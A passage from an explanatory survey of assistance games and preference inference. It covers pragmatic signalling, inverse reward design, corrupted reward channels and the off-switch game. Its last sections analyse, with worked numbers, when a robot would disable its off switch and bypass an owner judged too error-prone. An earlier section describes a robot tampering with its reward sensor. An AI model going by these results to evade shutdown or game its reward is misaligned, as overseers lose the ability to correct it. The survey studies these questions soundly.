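The trouble with stopping at R1 appears when one action suits two goals. As β grows, H0 comes to choose at random among the actions that are equally good for her goal. Suppose the action she takes is one of k best actions under her true goal, and one of m best actions under a rival goal. The likelihoods are then 1/k and 1/m. If R1 starts with belief b in the true goal and b′ in the rival, Bayes' rule gives

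(b/k) / (b/k + b′/m) = m·b / (m·b + k·b′)

This is always below 1 because the rival goal also explains her action, however rational she is. If k equals m, R1's belief does not change.

Lazarski and Fisac work this out for a building task. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other. The human adds a third, the assistant sees where she put it, and the assistant adds the fourth. Each can place a block at the side or on top. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1:

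| Her block | Assistant's block | Reward if she wants wide | Reward if she wants tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

A literal human who wants the wide shape has one good move, placing her block at the side, so k = 1. If she wants the tall shape, either move is a good start, so m = 2. When she places her block at the side, R1's belief in the wide shape can rise to at most 2b/(2b + 1 − b) = 2b/(1 + b).

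Suppose she wants the wide shape and R1 starts with a belief of 1/4 in it. If she places her block at the side, R1's belief can rise no higher than the ceiling of 2(1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 0.4. At that belief, a block at the side is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to R1 and a block on top is worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so R1 places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top instead, R1 becomes certain that she wants the tall shape, because a literal human who wanted the wide one would never do that. R1 then adds a block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Neither move gets her the wide shape, and the same happens whenever R1's starting belief in the true goal is below 1/3.

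### When one round of reasoning is enough

H2 chooses with R1's response in mind. Take the same starting belief of 1/4, and let R1 choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. After a block at the side, R1 also places its block at the side about 40% of the time. After a block on top, it places its own on top about 12% of the time. These figures give H2 the following expected rewards:

| | She places at the side | She places on top |
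|---|---|---|
| She wants wide | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| She wants tall | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Her best action is now to place her block at the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the tall one. R3 accounts for this, so as her β grows, it becomes certain that she wants the wide shape when it sees a block at the side, and it adds another block beside it.

This works in general if H2's best actions for different goals do not overlap and the best joint result for each goal is still within reach after she has signalled it. Lazarski and Fisac call such games action-separable. They prove that in these games, in the limit of full rationality, H2 and R3 do as well as a pair in which the assistant knew the goal from the start. No pair can do better, so neither player gains by changing strategy and further rounds of guessing are unnecessary. An algorithm can check the conditions and find the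 code in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of action pairs. The block game meets the conditions, because both signals lead to the full reward of 2. The sandwich game would fail the second condition if the idle turn reduced the reward.

The code is more fragile than the theorem implies, because it depends on errors by the imagined R1. If R1 never erred, it would build the tall shape whatever she did. Then, whichever shape she wanted, she would have no reason to prefer either move, and neither would carry information. R1's errors give her a reason to prefer one move, but that reason shrinks exponentially as the errors become rarer, so she must choose more exactly for her move to carry information. Even with R1 at β = 1, if her β is also 1, a block at the side raises R3's belief in the wide shape only to about 40%, and R3 builds the wrong shape. If her β is 5, that belief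 rises to about 86%.

The paper's experiment consists of calculations like these, without human participants. As the human's β rises, R1's belief levels off at the ceiling across a range of starting beliefs, while R3's belief passes one half and approaches certainty, even when it starts at 1%.

Lazarski and Fisac call R3 corrigible because the human can steer it to any goal on its list, regardless of what it initially believed. This differs from corrigibility in the sense of Soares and colleagues, since the block game has no off switch and gives the assistant nothing to gain by manipulating anyone. If the human wants a shape that is not on the list, neither of her two moves can convey that.

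### If the human is not teaching

A robot that reasons pragmatically draws stronger conclusions from the same action, which is a risk if the human was not trying to teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and must learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal human who is allowed on the grass takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability. A pedagogic human who is allowed on the grass always takes it, to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot's belief that the grass is forbidden rises to 2/3, the value given by the ceiling formula with b = 1/2. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is pedagogic, becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. It is wrong if she was a literal human who was allowed on the grass and happened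 to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game with a shared reward, the four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic human, pragmatic assistant
2. pedagogic human, literal assistant
3. literal human, literal assistant
4. literal human, pragmatic assistant

A pedagogic human does at least as well with a pragmatic assistant as with a literal one, because the pragmatic assistant is the best response to her. With a literal assistant, the pedagogic human by definition does at least as well as a literal human does. The literal human, in turn, does at least as well with a literal assistant as with a pragmatic one, because the literal assistant is the best response to her. It follows that a pair never does better when the assistant mistakes a literal human for a pedagogic one than when it makes the opposite mistake.

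The block game shows the size of the effect. Suppose that one person in four really does want the wide shape, that the assistant starts with that belief, and that humans and assistants are otherwise fully rational. These are the chances that the pair builds the right shape:

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic assistant | 62.5% | 100% |

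The literal assistant always ends up with the tall shape, which is right for three people in four. The pragmatic assistant serves everyone who wants the wide shape, but it fails literal humans who want the tall one and happen to start at the side. A pragmatic assistant with a literal human is therefore the worst pair, as the ranking implies. The ranking does not determine which mistake about the human is worse. In this example, mistaking a teacher for a literal human lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points compared with a correct guess about the same human, and the opposite mistake lowers it by 12.5.

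Lazarski and Fisac reply that, however accurate its model of the human, a pragmatic assistant responds more to what she does, so she has more control over the outcome. This is true in the block game, where a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it from the literal assistant, but a person who has learned the pragmatic assistant's code can get either shape. The reply doesn't change the ranking, which is based on expected reward rather than control. But the ranking also depends on the literal assistant starting with the right prior, since otherwise it would not be the best response to the literal human. If half of all people wanted the wide shape while the assistant still started with a prior of 1/4 for it, the literal assistant would be right 50% of the time and the pragmatic one 75%, even with humans who never teach. If the prior is right, the pragmatic assistant does better once more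 than a third of those who want the tall shape signal it on purpose. Which assistant is better therefore depends on whether wrong priors about goals are more common than wrong guesses about whether people teach.

Milli and Dragan studied the second of these using data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 online participants moved across a grid towards a goal. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a points penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would also receive the learner's points. Milli and Dragan gave the routes to a literal and a pragmatic assistant and counted how often each identified the true reward function.

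As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. But the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, though that difference was not significant. The pragmatic assistant should have done better with teachers, as it did when they were simulated. Real teachers evidently differed from the model, since only 70% of the teaching group fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. That explains part of the gap, but the pragmatic assistant was still ahead in this simulation, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

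Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic assistant a blend of the two models, which predicted the teachers' moves far better, but the assistant's guesses did not improve. They also prove that a model that predicts people's actions better can be worse for inferring what they want. Their counterexample can be adapted to the kitchen. On three mornings, people who want strong coffee press "strong" twice and "house blend" once. On six mornings, people who want decaf press "house blend" twice and "decaf" four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another wrongly predicts that people who want decaf press "house blend" two times in three. Starting from an even prior, an assistant with the accurate model learns nothing from a press of "house blend". With the inaccurate model, it favours decaf two to one, which is correct, since two of the three "house blend" presses came from people who wanted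 decaf. The model's error compensates for the error in the even prior, because people wanted decaf on six of the nine mornings.

Simulations by Malik and colleagues suggest that the human's behaviour matters more than the assistant's model of it. With four recipes, pedagogic humans got the right dish more than 90% of the time, averaged over four assistants, some literal and some pragmatic. Rational humans who did not teach got it about 70% of the time, and noisy humans about 41%. The averages for the different assistants ranged only from 66% to 77%. Consistent with these figures, Milli and Dragan suggest that designers might do better to build assistants that people find easy to teach, and that simple assistants may be the easiest.

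### Learning a code through repeated play

So far, both players have had to reason their way to a code before acting. If they play many rounds, they can find one by trial and error. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, θ may change every round, and the measure of success is the assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The best pair is the one that someone who knew every θ in advance would pick, and α is the fraction of its reward that the players aim for. Their methods use α = 1 − 1/e, about 63%. If the best pair would serve the right drink on 9,000 of 10,000 mornings, the target is about 5,690, and players who managed 5,500 would have a regret of 190. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall from the target per round approaches zero. The target is modest, since an assistant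 that ignores its owner and always brews strong coffee would beat it if 70% of mornings call for strong coffee.

Because the assistant sees each round's reward as well as the human's action, it needs no model of her. It keeps a separate record for each button, tries drinks after each press and shifts towards those that earned more. The human has the harder job of running an algorithm that works out policies for both players from the θs so far, and then playing her own policy. The algorithm is designed to change the policies rarely, because each change makes the assistant's records out of date. The regret is the shortfall of the policies she computes plus the reward lost while the assistant catches up after each change. It grows roughly as T^(3/4).

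A code agreed beforehand brings the rate down to roughly √T, the best possible apart from logarithmic factors, by removing most of the catching up. The assistant also has to know when the human is using the code, so before play the two draw a shared random sequence of button presses to announce it. When the human's algorithm switches policy, she enters the sequence and then the code for the new policy. With ten buttons, ten drinks and 10,000 mornings, the sequence is eight presses long and the code ten, so each switch causes at most 18 mornings of wrong drinks. The chance that she ever enters the sequence by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. This method requires an agreement in advance, which learning was supposed to replace. Whether players can reach √T without one is an open question.

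Practical algorithms would face the 63% barrier even if both players understood every message perfectly, because the difficulty lies in deciding which distinctions the code should make. The proof uses games in which her buttons don't affect the reward and serve only as messages. Suppose she has ten buttons and the assistant can make a thousand blends, each of which suits some tastes. A fixed policy for the assistant can use at most ten blends, one per button, so finding the best code means finding the ten blends that together suit the most tastes. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best answer is NP-hard.

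The guarantees also require that the sequence of θs does not depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose each θ in response to earlier rounds, there are games with three tastes and two buttons in which any pair of learners loses at least T/6 against the best fixed pair. The guarantees also do not cover an owner who stops liking whatever she was served yesterday, even though she is not an adversary. They do not cover an assistant that has to guess from her face whether she liked the coffee, because its records are only as accurate as the rewards it sees.

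## Comparisons, corrections, written rewards and language as evidence

In the games so far, the human has informed the assistant only through her moves. People who use real machines also pick the better of two results, push a robot's arm aside, press "stop", write down a reward function or say what they want. The assistant needs a rule for turning each of these actions into evidence about θ, and researchers at first devised such rules one at a time. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that a single formula covers most of them.

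### One formula for many kinds of feedback

The formula has two ingredients. One is the set C of options that the human chose from. The other is a map ψ, called the grounding, from each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The grounding is necessary because a reward function can score behaviour but cannot score a shove or a sentence. The human then follows the Boltzmann rule, applied to the behaviours:

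P(c | θ, C) = exp(β × R(ψ(c); θ)) / Σ exp(β × R(ψ(c′); θ)), where the sum runs over all options c′ in C.

If an option represents a range of behaviours, their average reward replaces R. The robot uses this probability as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Jeon and colleagues also justify the Boltzmann form on the grounds that it adds the fewest further assumptions about a person who settles for options close enough to the best.

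Comparisons are the easiest case, because the robot knows which options the person chose from and what each one stands for. Suppose it shows its owner two routes to the table, one across the rug and one around it, and she picks the second. Each option stands for the route itself. Her choice is evidence about the rug, but not about whether she wants the coffee brought to the table, since both routes end there. If she walks the route herself, the robot learns about both the rug and the coffee, because she could have taken many walks that never reach the table.

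The grounding for a physical correction is less obvious. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup over her laptop and she pushes its arm 10 cm to one side. Her options were all the pushes she could have made. Each push stands for a version of the planned path that keeps the same start and end but bends smoothly through the point where the push moves the arm. The robot can infer that she wants more distance from the laptop and that 10 cm is roughly enough, since she could have pushed further.

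A person with a "stop" button can press it or do nothing. Doing nothing stands for the rest of the robot's plan, and pressing the button stands for the plan up to that moment, followed by standing still. A press is therefore a comparison between those two behaviours, and the robot can learn something from it about its plans on other days too.

Jeon and colleagues fit several less obvious signals into the same scheme:

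| What the robot sees | What she could have done instead | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| She praises or scolds it | The other of the two | Praise: what it did. Scolding: what she had expected it to do |
| She gives an instruction | Give any other instruction | A random pick from the behaviours that fit the words |
| The carpet has no footprints | Leave the room in any other state | The past behaviour that leads to a room in this state |

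The instruction row shows how the option set affects the inference. A robot that never moves follows the literal instruction "keep off the rug", but an owner who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. Under the formula, her actual words are therefore evidence that she wants something else.

### How the assumed options change the inference

The robot sees what its owner chose but usually has to guess what else she considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences. Suppose, for example, that the robot is brewing strong coffee when its owner presses "stop". Getting a cup she wants is worth 1, getting a cup she does not want is worth −1, and getting no cup is worth 0. With β at 1.39, as in the earlier examples, each extra unit of reward makes her four times as likely to choose an option.

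Suppose a person can only press "stop" or let the robot finish. She presses "stop" with probability 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, if she wants strong coffee, and with probability 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%, if she wants decaf or no coffee at all. If the machine also has a "switch to decaf" button, someone who wants decaf would usually press that instead, so the probability that she presses "stop" falls to 1/(¼ + 1 + 4), or 19%.

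| She wants | Belief before | Chance of "stop", two options | Belief after | Chance of "stop", three options | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 20% | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| Decaf | 40% | 80% | 57% | 19% | 27% |
| No coffee | 20% | 80% | 29% | 67% | 47% |

A robot that assumes two options expects a cup of decaf to be worth 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14, so it starts one. Given the same press, prior and β, a robot that assumes three options expects the decaf to be worth about −0.47, so it leaves the machine idle. If the decaf button exists but the robot's model leaves it out, the robot responds to "stop" by making a cup that she probably does not want.

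The third option in this example is a correction, which is a different kind of feedback from a stop command. Jeon and colleagues call a person's choice among kinds of feedback a "meta-choice". They point out that this choice is itself evidence, because someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it.

If signals of different kinds are independent given θ, the robot can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods. It can also work out which kind of feedback to ask for next. In the simulated environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more informative later.

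The formula is convenient, but it doesn't include the assistant's belief. It therefore models the owner as a noisy sensor again and leaves out her reasons to teach.

### A written reward function as evidence

Designers often convey a goal by writing a reward function, and a robot that takes the function literally can do great harm. Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis that, under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed reward function that omits part of what a person cares about leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person.

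Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the robot treat the written function, which they call a proxy, as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy if it leads to behaviour she would truly approve of in the environment she wrote it for. Let w stand for the true weights on features such as grass and dirt, w̃ for the weights she wrote, and M̃ for the training environment. Then

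P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w·φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is the path the robot would take through M̃ if it followed w̃, and φ(ξ) counts the features along that path. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the designer's options are all the reward functions she might have written, and each stands for the behaviour it would cause in training.

In their example, an engineer named Alice wants her robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and avoid grass where it can. Her training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, and she writes a proxy reward that works well there. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. The proxy has no penalty for lava, so if the robot follows it literally, it drives straight in.

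In inverse reward design, the proxy gives the robot evidence about some of Alice's preferences but not others. The weight on grass is informative because, if Alice did not mind grass, a proxy that penalised it would have sent the robot on pointless detours in training, so she would have been less likely to write it. The weight on lava is uninformative because the training map has no lava, so every possible weight leads to the same behaviour. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged.

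But a robot that is uncertain about the lava may still cross it. Suppose its prior gives equal chances to a lava square being worth −10, 0 or 10, and that a shortcut across one such square gains 4 by saving four steps. The shortcut is then worth −6, 4 or 14, which averages 4, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among the rewards it considers plausible. The worst case here is −6, so it goes around. They acknowledge that the same caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar square that held a second pot of gold. They expected the robot to do better if it used its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

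Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because the worst case can change when the zero of the reward scale moves. If the robot measures every reward against staying where it is, it tends to stay there when it is very unsure. In preliminary trials, the best reference point was the average features the robot would have met in training, which made it fall back on familiar terrain. This may have worked because the test maps resembled the training maps.

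Exact inference takes a lot of computation because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every proxy that Alice might have written. One of the paper's approximations is to find the behaviour that the actual proxy produces in training, pretend that Alice demonstrated it β times, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. This works because the proxy is evidence only about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

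"Inverse Reward Design" tested the idea on simulated maps, measuring how often the robot entered lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. In one condition, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. At test, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass, so a robot that took its reward function literally could mistake lava for the target. The robot that used inverse reward design had no reason to trust either sensor over the other, so it headed for the square that both identified as the target.

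In a harder condition, the robot saw 50 raw numbers for each square instead of terrain labels, and none of the numbers was an indicator for lava. Inverse reward design still reduced entries into lava when the proxy was a linear function of those numbers. All the methods did much worse when the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target before the robot evaluated it.

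No human designer took part, and the model of the designer covers only random slips, not systematic blind spots. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, points out that the method also requires the robot to know which proxies the designer chose from and how an agent would behave under each. The robot must also know the environment she had in mind. If Alice considered lava and deliberately left it unpenalised, a robot that believes she thought only of dirt and grass will discard that information.

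### Instructions and descriptions

An owner can give her robot an instruction, such as "make me a decaf", or a description that tells it about her preferences, such as "caffeine keeps me awake". *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) found that which of the two helps more depends on how long the listener will have to act alone.

In their setting, a guide advises a tourist picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours and three textures, and each colour and texture adds a fixed amount to a mushroom's value. Every patch contains three kinds. An instruction names one kind, and a literal listener picks that kind if the patch has it and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2".

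The guide sees the first patch but none of the later ones. If the tourist will visit H patches in all, the value of saying u is

(1/H) × (reward in this patch after u) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward in a future patch after u)

The horizon H measures how independently the tourist has to act. Any given mushroom appears in only a third of the 84 possible patches, so an instruction to pick it gives no guidance in the rest. Suppose the instruction "make me a decaf" earns 1 today and 0.5 on each later occasion, while the description "caffeine keeps me awake" earns 0.8 today and 0.6 on each later occasion. Both earn a total of 2.0 over three occasions, and the description earns more over four or more.

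In the simulations, instructions were better at a horizon of one, where they earned the highest possible average reward of 1.75. Descriptions came close because each patch had only three mushrooms, so a single feature often picked out the best one. Instructions have a larger advantage when there are more options. At longer horizons descriptions were better, and simulated guides who could use both kinds eventually used only descriptions. In one example the guide ended up describing green, which was irrelevant to the patch in front of her but mattered most for later ones.

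A listener can learn more by asking why the guide chose her words, but it then needs to know which horizon she had in mind. "Pick the spotted red one" may mean only that it beats the other two in this patch. If the listener assumes she was thinking of the whole trip, it will infer more about the rewards than the instruction supports. Milli and Dragan found this risk in assuming that people are teaching. Sumers and colleagues reduce it by having the listener infer the horizon together with the rewards. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking about the present patch, and a description suggests that she was thinking further ahead.

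They then recruited people to act as guides. After screening, 99 participants had produced 2,772 pieces of advice, at horizons of one, two and four. All but three used a mix of both kinds, and they favoured instructions at a horizon of one and descriptions at the longer horizons, as the model predicts. Sumers and colleagues passed this advice to several simulated listeners, which then went on learning by trial and error:

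| Listener | Average reward in future patches | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Has no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Takes the advice literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, told the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Two other pragmatic listeners, which assumed a fixed horizon, scored 0.83 and 0.91 on future reward. The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better on future reward than the one given the true horizon, apparently because the participants did not follow the theory exactly. The one given the true horizon did slightly better on regret.

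The participants were also more honest than the model. A guide who cares only about the tourist's reward may do better to exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, because a literal listener then avoids more mistakes. Participants regularly chose the weaker, true statement instead. A listener that could rely on this honesty could draw stronger conclusions from what people say.

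The experiment tested what people choose to say when they cannot be misunderstood. Participants could send only one message, which they picked from drop-down menus whose meanings were fixed in advance. The experiment did not test whether a machine can work out what people mean in ordinary speech.

### When the signal itself is wrong

These methods allow for noise, but they require a rough model of how the signal relates to what the human wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies signals that are systematically wrong in some situations. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the sensor gives the same false reading every time.

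Everitt and colleagues give each state s a true reward Ṙ(s) and an observed reward R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), where C_s is the corruption in that state. The robot sees only R̂. If the corruption can take any form, the robot cannot learn the true rewards. For every world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which each true reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption makes all the observations identical, so any true reward the robot gains in one world is lost in the other. They deduce that every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

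Assuming that corruption is rare does not help enough. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" considers a robot that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward, and describes CIRL as one approach to building such robots. Even if at most two of ten risky states are corrupt, the robot's long-run regret can be 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1. After exploring, the robot settles on the state that looks best, but the same observations could have come from a world where that state is corrupt and nearly worthless. This is a worst-case result, so a robot with a good prior may do much better in most worlds.

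The robot learns the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, through the sensor that the shower has broken, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict the sensor's reading. Everitt and colleagues call such a state self-observing. To fix this, they propose decoupled feedback, in which the robot receives reports in one state about the reward of another.

Suppose the kitchen and the shower are each worth 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one of the two rooms corrupts the reports it receives there:

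| Reports cover | Received in the kitchen | Received in the shower | True values still possible (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the room it is in | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rooms | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other pair of true values would mean that both rooms were corrupt, which the robot has ruled out. If the reports about the shower differ, the robot knows that one room is corrupt but not which one. It can use a report from a third room to tell. If the reports in the hall and the kitchen both give the shower a value of 0, then the shower is the corrupt room.

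If at most q states are corrupt, the robot can learn a state's true reward when it gets reports about that state from more than 2q states, or from one state it knows is safe. If every state meets one of these conditions, and the robot can always get from any state to any other, it can learn the whole reward function in finite expected time. Its average regret then approaches zero.

The human's actions in CIRL provide this kind of feedback, because her choice in one state shows which of the states reachable from there she prefers. Stories about how people behave and occasional careful evaluations by a supervisor can also provide it.

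Majority voting works only if errors depend on where the robot is when it receives a report. An owner who is mistaken about how caffeine affects her sleep, or who judges the robot's work from an incomplete view of it, will give the same wrong verdict whether the robot is in the kitchen, the shower or the hall. Everitt and colleagues say that a systematically irrational human probably calls for different assumptions. Quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best, may still help in such cases. It limits the damage when truly good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

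### Limits on how much feedback can carry

Even an accurate channel carries a limited amount of information. Eight buttons can convey at most 3 bits per press, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Two recent papers try to derive limits on alignment from limits like this.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models human feedback as two stages in a row. The person first forms a judgement about what she wants, and then expresses it. The capacity C of the whole channel, meaning the information it can carry, cannot exceed that of the narrower stage. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, and acting on the wrong one costs at least L. By Fano's inequality, a standard result that links information to errors in guessing, the expected loss is at least

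L × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

With 1,024 targets (10 bits), a capacity of 3 bits and a loss of 1 for any wrong answer, the expected loss is at least 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. If the channel is a single press of one of eight buttons, the expected loss is above 0.99, because eight signals can identify at most eight targets. The bound is lower because it covers every channel that carries 3 bits on average. One such channel reveals the target 30% of the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is about 0.7.

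The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot push the loss below this floor. The conclusion depends on every target being new and on the system receiving one feedback signal about it before acting. If the same person answers repeatedly about a stable goal, the information in her answers accumulates, and ten reliable yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one target in 1,024. In CIRL, θ never changes, so the relevant capacity is that of the human's whole action history, which can grow with every round.

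Cao pairs the floor with an upper bound on how much worse a trained system does on new cases than on its training data. The bound depends on √(D/2n), where D measures how far training moved the system from its starting point and n is the number of examples. Cao shows that D is on average at most nC plus some other terms, where C is the channel's capacity. Substituting this for D cancels n and gives a bound of at least √(C/2), with C in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). For a 3-bit channel, that is about 1.02. Since the loss never exceeds 1, capacity alone gives no useful upper bound for such a channel.

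The theory also assumes clearly separated targets, independent examples and a human whose answers do not depend on her earlier ones. Nobody has measured C for people who give feedback to AI systems, and Cao leaves this to future work. Nobody knows what M would be for something as broad as human values, either.

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, derives a limit on communication from differences in memory. An agent with little memory cannot tell all histories apart, so it groups them into classes. In one example, an agent with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 classes, while one with a single state distinguishes 289. At least one of the smaller agent's classes must therefore contain three or more of the larger agent's, but a one-bit message can separate only two.

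Nixon proves that if all the classes come up equally often, the larger agent must send at least log₂ 781 − log₂ 289 ≈ 1.43 bits per step for the smaller agent to fully match the larger one's beliefs, actions and expected rewards. When some classes come up more often than others, the required rate can be much lower, by a factor of up to 19 in one benchmark. The theorem assumes a finite POMDP, a noiseless channel and two agents that share the same history. Messages can change how the receiver uses its memory but cannot increase that memory.

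Nixon describes the threshold as a minimum for the feedback in RLHF, but that application has the AI sending and the human receiving, whereas RLHF feedback goes from the human to the AI. If the theorem applies to people at all, it limits how well an AI system can convey its intentions to a person who can hold fewer distinctions in mind than the system can. That matters more for oversight than for learning preferences. The threshold for a human overseer is unknown, because Nixon's experiments used eight simulated environments and nobody has counted the classes of history that a person can tell apart.

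## The off-switch game: a shutdown command as evidence

Even a single bit can support oversight if it decides whether a plan goes ahead. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when an assistant that could act without permission would choose to ask for it. Their game is an assistance game with one round. In the example of the coffee robot and the black-market beans, the robot moves first and has three options. It can buy the beans at once, bypassing its owner (for example, by disabling its off switch), which is worth U, the plan's value to her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can show her the plan and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead, worth U, or switches the robot off, worth 0.

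The owner knows U. The robot shares her reward but has only a belief about U, which is assumed to be correct in the model. Her decision is the only further evidence the robot can get. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance the beans are fine, making the plan worth 4, and a 30% chance they are stolen, making it worth −6.

### Why waiting for a rational owner costs nothing

Buying the beans at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average. That is better than switching off, so a robot with nobody to consult would buy them.

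A rational owner allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. In the example this is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8.

The general result follows from the fact that max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0. Its average therefore can't be less than the average of U or less than 0:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

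The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the difference between the two sides Δ, the robot's incentive to let its owner switch it off. For a rational owner,

Δ = min{ P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] }

In the example, the first term is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and the second is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so Δ, the smaller of the two, is 1.8. The first term is the gain from waiting rather than acting, because the two differ only when she stops the plan. The second is the gain from waiting rather than switching off. The inequality is strict only when both terms are positive, which happens exactly when the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

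The argument works only if her decision depends on U. Suppose there is no owner, and lightning disables the robot half the time while it waits, regardless of the quality of the beans. Waiting is then worth half of 1.0, which is less than acting. With any fixed chance of interruption, waiting yields some fraction of E[U], so it is never worth more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the finding of Soares and colleagues that a machine could at best be indifferent to its button.

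The theorem also assumes, as CIRL does, that the assistant already maximises the human's reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an assistant is a difficult open problem, and instead proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown.

### When the owner makes mistakes

Now suppose that the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

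0.7 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 6 × e = 2.8 − 4.6e

This falls below 1.0 when e is greater than 1.8/4.6, or about 0.39. The robot therefore consults an owner who is right 65% of the time and bypasses one who is right 60% of the time.

The threshold is the value of e above which a shutdown command is too weak as evidence to change the robot's decision. When e is 10%, a command to stop raises the robot's belief that the beans are stolen from 30% to 79%, and the plan's expected value falls from 1.0 to about −3.9. When e is 39%, the same command raises that belief only to 40%, and the plan's expected value falls to 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0. With an even less reliable owner, buying the beans would still have positive expected value after a "stop", so the robot gains nothing by giving her the chance to say it.

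The robot's confidence affects how many mistakes it will tolerate:

| Belief that the beans are fine | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a faultless owner | Error rate above which it bypasses her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 3.96 | 1.5% |

The theorem guarantees that a very confident robot will still defer to a perfectly rational human, but very few real people would be reliable enough for it to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the robot is completely certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

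*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion in a version where the human first sends the assistant information about her preferences. The assistant learns a model of her utility, then acts, does nothing or defers. It never disables its switch if she is fully rational. If she is not, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility, and this holds under several models of human error. The practical advice is to avoid machine learning models that output a single estimate of what people want with no measure of its uncertainty.

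### How much uncertainty, and how reliable a human

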